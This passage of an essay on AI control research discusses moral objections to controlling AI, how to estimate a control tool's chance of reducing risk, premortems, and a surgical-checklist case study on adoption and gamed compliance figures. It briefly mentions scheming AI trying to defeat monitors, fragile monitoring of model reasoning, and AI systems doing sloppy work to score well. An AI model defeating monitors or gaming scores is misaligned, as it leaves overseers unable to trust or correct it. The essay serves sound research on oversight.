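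The deals would be hard to make credible too. Some control tests depend on deceiving a model about its situation, so a model would have reason to doubt a promise of payment from the same company. Another defender of control conceded that it weakens an AI system's bargaining position but didn't think it otherwise made the system's situation notably worse.

The moral objection could threaten adoption of control even if Shlegeris is right. Kulveit recalls that when Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot, began behaving strangely in 2023, some people wanted to free it. He also expects company staff to have deep and meaningful conversations with the models they work with. If many customers or engineers came to believe that these systems could suffer, a monitoring team would have trouble justifying its work, and the name "AI control" would make that harder. A company that found its safeguards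 expensive could then remove them and claim to be doing so for the models' sake. Control researchers could make this less likely by supporting decent treatment of AI systems early, while doing so is easy and nobody can mistake it for a concession.

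## How should a researcher estimate these risks before choosing a project?

A control project reduces risk only if the technique works, a developer adopts it, it covers the risky uses, it stays on, and someone acts on its alarms. Before starting, a researcher can roughly estimate the chance that all five conditions will hold by guessing the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplying the guesses.

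Suppose a researcher is choosing between two tools. An approval tool stops an AI agent before its riskiest actions and waits for a person to allow them. An overnight reader lets the agents work and has another AI model go through their records afterwards. The approval tool is more likely to work, because it can stop an action before it does any damage, but engineers have to wait for it. (These probabilities are invented, as are all the later ones about control projects.)

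| | Approval tool | Overnight reader |
|---|---|---|
| It works | 70% | 50% |
| A developer takes it up | 40% | 70% |
| It covers the risky uses | 60% | 60% |
| It stays on when it becomes costly | 70% | 85% |
| Someone acts on its alarms | 50% | 50% |
| All five | about 6% | about 9% |

The overnight reader has the higher total, even though it is the weaker technique, because companies are more likely to install it and leave it running. But the totals don't include how much risk each tool would remove if it succeeded. The approval tool would still be the better choice if a successful one would remove more than about 1.5 times as much risk as a successful overnight reader.

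Each guess assumes that the earlier conditions hold. A company that accepts the approval tool despite the annoyance is probably more careful than most, so it is also more likely to keep the tool on and act on its alarms. If the researcher ignored this and used figures for the average company, such as 40% for coverage, 50% for staying on and 30% for acting on alarms, the approval tool would score 1.7%, less than a third of the figure in the table. People can wrongly reject almost any project this way, by listing enough obstacles and forgetting that a project that gets past one is more likely to get past the next.

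The totals are also very sensitive to small errors. If all five guesses are a fifth too high, the total is about 2.5 times too high, so the difference between 9% and 6% is not enough reason to choose the overnight reader.

The individual guesses are more useful than the total, because they show where more work would help. If the researcher improved the approval tool's chance of working from 70% to 90%, the total would rise to 7.6%. If they made the tool less annoying and raised uptake from 40% to 60%, the total would rise to 8.8%. Raising the chance that someone acts on an alarm from 50% to 75% would also bring the total to 8.8%. Most control researchers are better at the technical improvement and will enjoy it more, so they have reason to check whether it is the one the project needs.

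### The trap in averages

An uptake figure of 40% can hide a large difference between companies. Suppose half of all developers are careful and 70% of them adopt a tool, while only 10% of the careless half do. Average adoption is 40%. But if the careless companies carry 80% of the risk, the share of the risk at companies that adopt the tool is only

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%

With 22% in place of 40%, the approval tool's total falls from about 6% to about 3%.

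A researcher may reduce more risk by concentrating on careful companies, even if getting another 5% of careless companies to adopt the tool would cover as much risk as getting another 20% of careful ones. Careless companies are more likely to leave gaps in coverage, switch the tool off or ignore it. Suppose a careful company that adopts a working tool has a 21% chance of meeting the last three conditions, as in the table, while a careless one has a 4% chance. Then the extra 20% of careful companies would reduce risk about five times as much as the extra 5% of careless ones.

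The researcher therefore has to do the calculation separately for each kind of company and add up the results. Just counting adopters can give the wrong answer, and so can focusing only on the companies where the risk is highest.

### What to ask about a project

The guesses usually improve once the researcher talks to someone who works at a developer. It helps to ask who exactly would switch the tool on. "The safety team" may be a good answer for the overnight reader, but the approval tool probably needs the agreement of whoever runs the company's coding agents. If the researcher can't think of anyone with both the authority and a reason to do it, an estimate of 40% is too high.

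Someone at a company may support a safety measure for reasons that have little to do with its cost. In its post on the safety-usefulness tradeoff, Redwood Research suggests that when companies act under outside pressure, people should judge a proposed measure by how much effort it would take to get companies to adopt it. That effort depends partly on how easy the request is to understand, which groups like it, and whether anyone can verify that the company complied. A measure that a board member can explain in one sentence may be easier to get adopted than a cheaper one that takes an hour to explain.

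The researcher should next find out whose work the tool would disturb, since compliance overhead can get even a cheap measure removed. A rough count of the people affected and the minutes they would lose is enough. If the approval tool would interrupt 500 engineers twice a day, halving the interruptions might do more good than catching a few more attacks.

A researcher can also ask whether other companies could use the result. A tool that depends on one developer's internal software can still be worth an employee's time to build, but an outsider should usually prefer a tool that would work elsewhere.

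Outsiders also need to be able to test the tool, and *ControlConf 2026* notes that control techniques vary widely in how easily they can be tested this way. One speaker, Tanya Verma of the company Tinfoil, described secure hardware that would let an auditor run checks alongside a developer's models without seeing the developer's work. Such research could raise the last few probabilities for many other people's tools, though it doesn't catch any misbehaving AI by itself.

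The researcher should then imagine someone who installs the tool because a manager said so, keeps the default settings and never reads the instructions. Some tools would still provide most of their protection, while others would provide none. If the safety manager at the invented haulage company ignores every email, a fatigue alarm that only sends emails does no good, but one that sounds in the driver's cab still does some.

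Finally, a researcher can ask whether the tool will still be useful when AI models change. Most misbehaviour by today's agents isn't scheming, so a tool that handles it well may not be much use against a schemer. A tool that catches only schemers could miss harm from AI systems whose main goal is to score well on the task in front of them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research spoke at the conference about such systems, which could still do a lot of harm through sloppy work that nobody can easily check. Bowen Baker of OpenAI warned that people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning is fragile, and his team is releasing tests that track it. A method for testing monitors may remain useful after all of today's monitors are obsolete.

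A researcher could answer most of the questions above with an afternoon's work and a few conversations, which is little time compared with a year spent on a tool that nobody could install. Researchers can overdo this kind of planning, though. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews from 2023 and early 2024 with 17 specialists about how their field might prevent a catastrophe. A handful objected that people in AI safety already spend too much time thinking about theories of impact, and they may well be right about someone who spends months on it.

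### Imagining that the project has failed

People who have chosen a project tend to overlook the ways it could fail, and their colleagues may not want to seem disloyal by mentioning them. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised a remedy called the premortem in a 2007 article for *Harvard Business Review*. Before the work begins, the team assumes that the project has failed, and everyone separately writes down why. They then compare their reasons and change the plan. Because the exercise assumes failure, nobody has to argue that it is likely.

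Control researchers should probably assume something more specific, that the technique passed every test and still prevented nothing. Otherwise they will mostly list technical problems, which they would have thought of anyway. A history of the approval tool might go like this:

> One developer ran the tool for a year. In the spring, engineers rushing to launch a product got a two-week exemption that nobody remembered to end. The manager who had wanted the tool moved to another team. In August, an agent did serious damage from an exempt account, and the company concluded that the tool didn't work.

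Each event in the story suggests something the team could do before the project begins. For example, exemptions could expire automatically, and the developer could name two people to maintain the tool. If most of the team independently write in their histories that the exemption never ended, the estimated 70% chance of the tool staying on looks too high. It would also help to invite an engineer who would have to use the tool, since they will imagine different failures than the people building it.

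There isn't much evidence that premortems work. In experiments published in 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when it was only possible, though more reasons aren't necessarily better ones. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins compared the premortem with other ways of criticising a plan and found that it reduced people's confidence the most. That is useful if they were overconfident, as people with a new plan often are. Neither study shows that projects which begin with a premortem succeed more often, and Klein was testing his own method. Still, a premortem takes about an hour, so even a small benefit would make it worth doing.

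### A checklist that did well in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical safety checklist is an example of a cheap safety measure that did very well in an early study and much less well once a government promoted it everywhere. The surgical team confirms its 19 items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they check that they have the right patient, introduce themselves by name and role, and count the sponges.

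*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. The study didn't randomly assign operating rooms to use it, because staff would have carried the new habits from one room to another.

The larger study came from Ontario, where the government had announced that hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared two three-month periods at each of 101 hospitals, one ending three months before the hospital introduced the checklist and the other beginning three months after.

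| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 operations |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Use of the checklist | 57% of patients got all six of the safety steps that researchers tracked | Hospitals reported at least 98% after June 2010 |

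The falls in the eight-hospital study were statistically significant and those in Ontario were not, but the checklist may still have had an effect in Ontario. The results there are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. Although they rule out a benefit as large as the first study's, the small fall in deaths, if real, would amount to about 64 lives saved in three months.

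One possible explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist mostly as a formality. Each of the eight hospitals in the first study needed a local project leader and its administration's support, and the researchers visited every site. Ontario's hospitals could get supporting materials, and nearly all ran some kind of educational programme, but nobody required formal team training. In HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, Urbach suggested that a mandate may not achieve what motivated hospitals achieve on their own.

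Interviews with staff support this. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) spoke to 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada. Many said their hospital had introduced the checklist with little training or time to try it out. Hospitals often rewrote it to fit existing habits, sometimes losing the conversations between team members it was meant to prompt. Some surgeons refused to take part, and one nurse said there were no consequences for not using it. Most people invited to the study declined or didn't reply, so those who took part may have had stronger opinions than average.

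The first study may also have overstated the checklist's effect. Deaths after surgery were already falling in many places, and people often work more carefully when they know that researchers are watching. Haynes and colleagues found that having a data collector in the room made no difference, but every team still knew about the project. At one hospital in a rich country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though 94% of patients got all six safety steps both before and after it adopted the checklist. Better teamwork might explain the drop, but so might chance.

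Ontario's hospitals were also more like the four in rich countries than the four in poorer ones. The death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6% in the rich countries' hospitals, a change that was not statistically significant, and from 2.1% to 1.0% in the poorer countries' hospitals. So Ontario probably had less to gain.

Later evidence suggests that support for hospitals matters. In *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), Haynes and others studied a voluntary programme in South Carolina that included training and coaching. Deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals that completed it, and rose slightly at 44 others. But hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may be better at improving in general.

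Leading researchers on both sides debated this in 2019, in Urbach, Dimick and colleagues' *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Haynes and Atul Gawande cited a 39% fall in surgical deaths in Scotland, where the authorities carefully supported a mandatory checklist. They also complained that the Ontario study measured results too soon and included many operations, such as eye surgery, that few patients die from. Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that the impressive results come from selected hospitals or patients. They pointed out that the only published randomised trial, at two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths.

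Results from a Dutch hospital show how selection can mislead. Staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations, and those patients did much better than patients had before it was introduced. Patients whose teams didn't complete any of it did worse than before. An unused checklist can't have harmed them, so they were probably harder or more urgent cases, and the patients with completed checklists were probably easier ones.

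Both sides are probably partly right. The checklist probably helps when hospitals take it seriously, but by less than the first study suggested. *Safety of surgery*, a review of the meta-analyses, reports that they agree the checklist reduces deaths and complications, but it rates confidence in their results as critically low.

A good early result for a control technique should therefore raise the researcher's estimate of the first probability by less than it seems to warrant, because part of the result may come from the enthusiasts who ran the test. If the approval tool worked because its inventors spent two weeks sitting beside the engineers, the researcher should either plan to provide that help everywhere or expect a worse result.

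The checklist also shows that average adoption can hide low adoption in the places that may benefit most. *Checking in on the Checklist* (Buissonniere, 2019) reports that almost 90% of operating rooms in highly developed countries had adopted it. *WHO's life-saving surgical checklist poorly adopted in low-income countries* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health) describes poor adoption in low-income countries. Yet in the first study, deaths had fallen more in the hospitals in poorer countries.

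The comparison with surgical checklists has limits. Surgeons want their patients to live, whereas a company can profit from skipping a safeguard, and no patient tries to defeat the checklist as a scheming AI would try to defeat a monitor. Some differences favour control. Software can check every action without getting bored or dismissing the task as pointless, so a monitor depends less on its users' goodwill until it raises an alarm.

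Failed control measures will also be much harder to detect. Researchers could study 200,000 surgical operations in Ontario and count the deaths. Nobody can do that for catastrophes that have never happened, so a useless monitor could run for years at every developer without anyone noticing. Testing monitors with planted attacks is the nearest substitute for such a study, which is another reason to prefer tools that outsiders can test.

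### Numbers that drift away from real use

Ontario's hospitals reported at least 98% compliance with the surgical safety checklist because the government had asked for that number. Facey, Baxter and colleagues later found out how one large teaching hospital in the province produced its figure (*Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, 2024). They watched 51 operations between 2017 and 2019 and interviewed the nurses responsible for the records.

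Nurses often ticked every box before the surgeon made the first cut. The team rarely held the discussion that was supposed to end each operation, but its box was always ticked. Nurses did this because the hospital wanted every chart to be complete, a missing tick could come back as an error three weeks later, and some nurses believed the software wouldn't let them finish unless they answered "yes". Nurses also didn't want to challenge surgeons about skipped steps. Nobody audited the hospital's reported figures.

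This was one hospital, years after the checklist arrived, so it can't explain the whole Ontario result. But it shows how a number can become worthless without anyone setting out to deceive the public. A complete form was originally evidence that people had used the checklist, but once managers rewarded complete forms, nurses filled them in whether or not that had happened.

A developer's monitoring figures could become misleading in the same way. If managers want to see a reviewer's decision on every serious alert, a tired reviewer will learn to click "harmless". The company could then accurately report that it had reviewed 100% of its serious alerts.

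Control researchers face a version of this problem. Without access to any company, they can measure how many planted attacks a monitor catches and how much it reduces the model's usefulness. These results are easy to compare and publish, and are a sensible place to start. But a researcher can keep improving them for years without asking whether anyone has installed the monitor. A better score raises at most the first of the five probabilities.

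Recording a second number that is closer to real use and harder to improve by accident would help. For the approval tool, this could be the share of agents that still go through it six months after installation, or the time between a planted alert and someone stopping the agent. The people collecting the data should observe what staff do instead of asking them, and staff should be able to report skipped steps without getting into trouble. A perfect score should raise suspicion, because even in the eight-hospital study, where people were trying hard, staff missed at least one of the six safety steps for 43% of patients.

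Researchers could also write down at the start what the number they plan to publish is supposed to predict. For example, they could describe what a company should do differently if its monitor catches 90% of planted attacks instead of 80%. If they can't think of anything, they should probably stop trying to reach 95%.

### When a low chance of adoption is no reason to stop

Some tools are worth building although no company wants them yet, because a serious accident could change companies' minds. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of adopting the approval tool in normal times and a 60% chance after a bad accident, and that there is a 30% chance of such an accident. The overall chance of adoption is then

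0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%

More than four fifths of that comes from the accident. A researcher who asked companies about the tool today and heard "no" from almost all of them would badly underestimate it.

Holding a tool in reserve only works if it is ready to use. During a pause like OpenAI's 11-day one in September 2026, a company might accept a measure it had refused a month earlier, but it won't wait a year for someone to invent one. The tool therefore needs working code, recent tests on current models, and someone inside the company who knows it exists.

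A control tool prepared for a crisis needs instructions too, because a company in a hurry can adopt it as badly as a reluctant company would. Urbach and colleagues note that Britain's National Health Service began introducing the surgical checklist nationwide within weeks of the first study's publication. Haynes and Gawande say that in England, after an early mandate without enough support, staff completed the paperwork at very high rates but used the checklist inconsistently. Someone preparing a control tool could write the training material and a plan for the first week in advance, which may help more than improving the tool further.

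Research has to be maintained to stay ready for use, and a monitor for today's models may need rebuilding every few months. So this argument is strongest for work that ages slowly, such as a way to shut down agents quickly or a plan for investigating an incident, and weakest for a tool that depends on the details of one model. It is also easy to misuse, because a researcher whose tool nobody wants can claim to be waiting for a crisis. A fair test is to name the kind of accident that would make a company want the tool, and explain why the company would choose it over simply buying better security.

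A project with a low chance of success can also be acceptable as part of a portfolio. If ten projects each have a 6% chance of success and fail for unrelated reasons, there is about a 46% chance that at least one will succeed. But if they all depend on the same managers acting on alarms, and there is a 50% chance that the managers will, the chance of at least one success drops to 36%, even though each project still has a 6% chance by itself. Adding more projects that depend on these managers could never raise it above 50%, because they all fail if the managers don't act.

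A single researcher can't run ten projects but can look at what others in the field are doing. If most of them are building monitors that need an attentive manager, a tool that pauses an agent automatically has extra value, even if it is no more likely to succeed than the monitors. A project to find out what would make managers respond also has extra value, because it could make all of those monitors more likely to succeed.
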